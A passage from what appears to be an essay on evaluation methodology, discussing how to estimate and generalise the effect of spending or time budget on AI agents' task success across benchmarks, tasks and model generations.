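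Companies could also randomly vary budgets for users who agree to it. Failing that, a change in usage limits could serve as a natural experiment. Suppose a higher limit raises average spending by 50 percent and the success rate by 2 percentage points, while a similar group of users with an unchanged limit sees no change. This implies a return of about 11 points per tenfold increase in spending (2 / log₁₀ 1.5). The estimate is valid only if the new limit affects success through spending alone. If users attempt harder tasks in response, the estimate will be too low.

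### Would the estimates carry over?

Estimates from one set of tasks may predict others poorly. When *AutoDataBench* gave the same agent the same increase in time on three kinds of work, the agent's score rose from 0.31 to 0.56 on business workflows, from 0.06 to 0.44 on command-line tasks and from 0.18 to 0.62 on scientific computing. The gain ranged from 1.8-fold to about sevenfold, though with only eight tasks of each kind, chance may explain some of that range.

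Giving each task its own budget slope in the equation makes it possible to estimate how much the effect of budget varies between tasks. If a tenfold increase in budget adds 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between tasks, the gain on a new task could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 16 points. More runs on the same tasks would make the average more precise but would not narrow that range.

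Adding tasks usually improves the estimate more than repeating runs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the choice of tasks contributed 3.3 to 5.5 points of uncertainty, while run-to-run variation contributed only 0.4 to 1.9. Task difficulty also differs between models. The scores of the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks, so the function needs a separate constant for each combination of task and model.

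The direction of an effect may carry over better than its size. When Nabi and colleagues renamed the functions in some programs to make them less familiar, success without a tight budget cap fell from 77 to 60 percent. A tight cap still reduced success, by 25 points on the renamed programs compared with 16 on the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. But a weaker model solved 11 percent of tasks without a tight cap and none with one, so its response to budget differed greatly from the stronger model's.

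Two models are too few to show how much coefficients vary between models, and both would probably be out of date before the experiment ended. Evaluators could keep the estimates current by running a small subset of the cells on each major new model. Before each round, they should publish the equation's predictions for that model, including predictions for some tasks that no earlier model had attempted. If the predictions of the budget slope were accurate for several generations, a few cheap runs would be enough to place a new model on the curve. Otherwise, evaluators would have to repeat most of the experiment for every generation.
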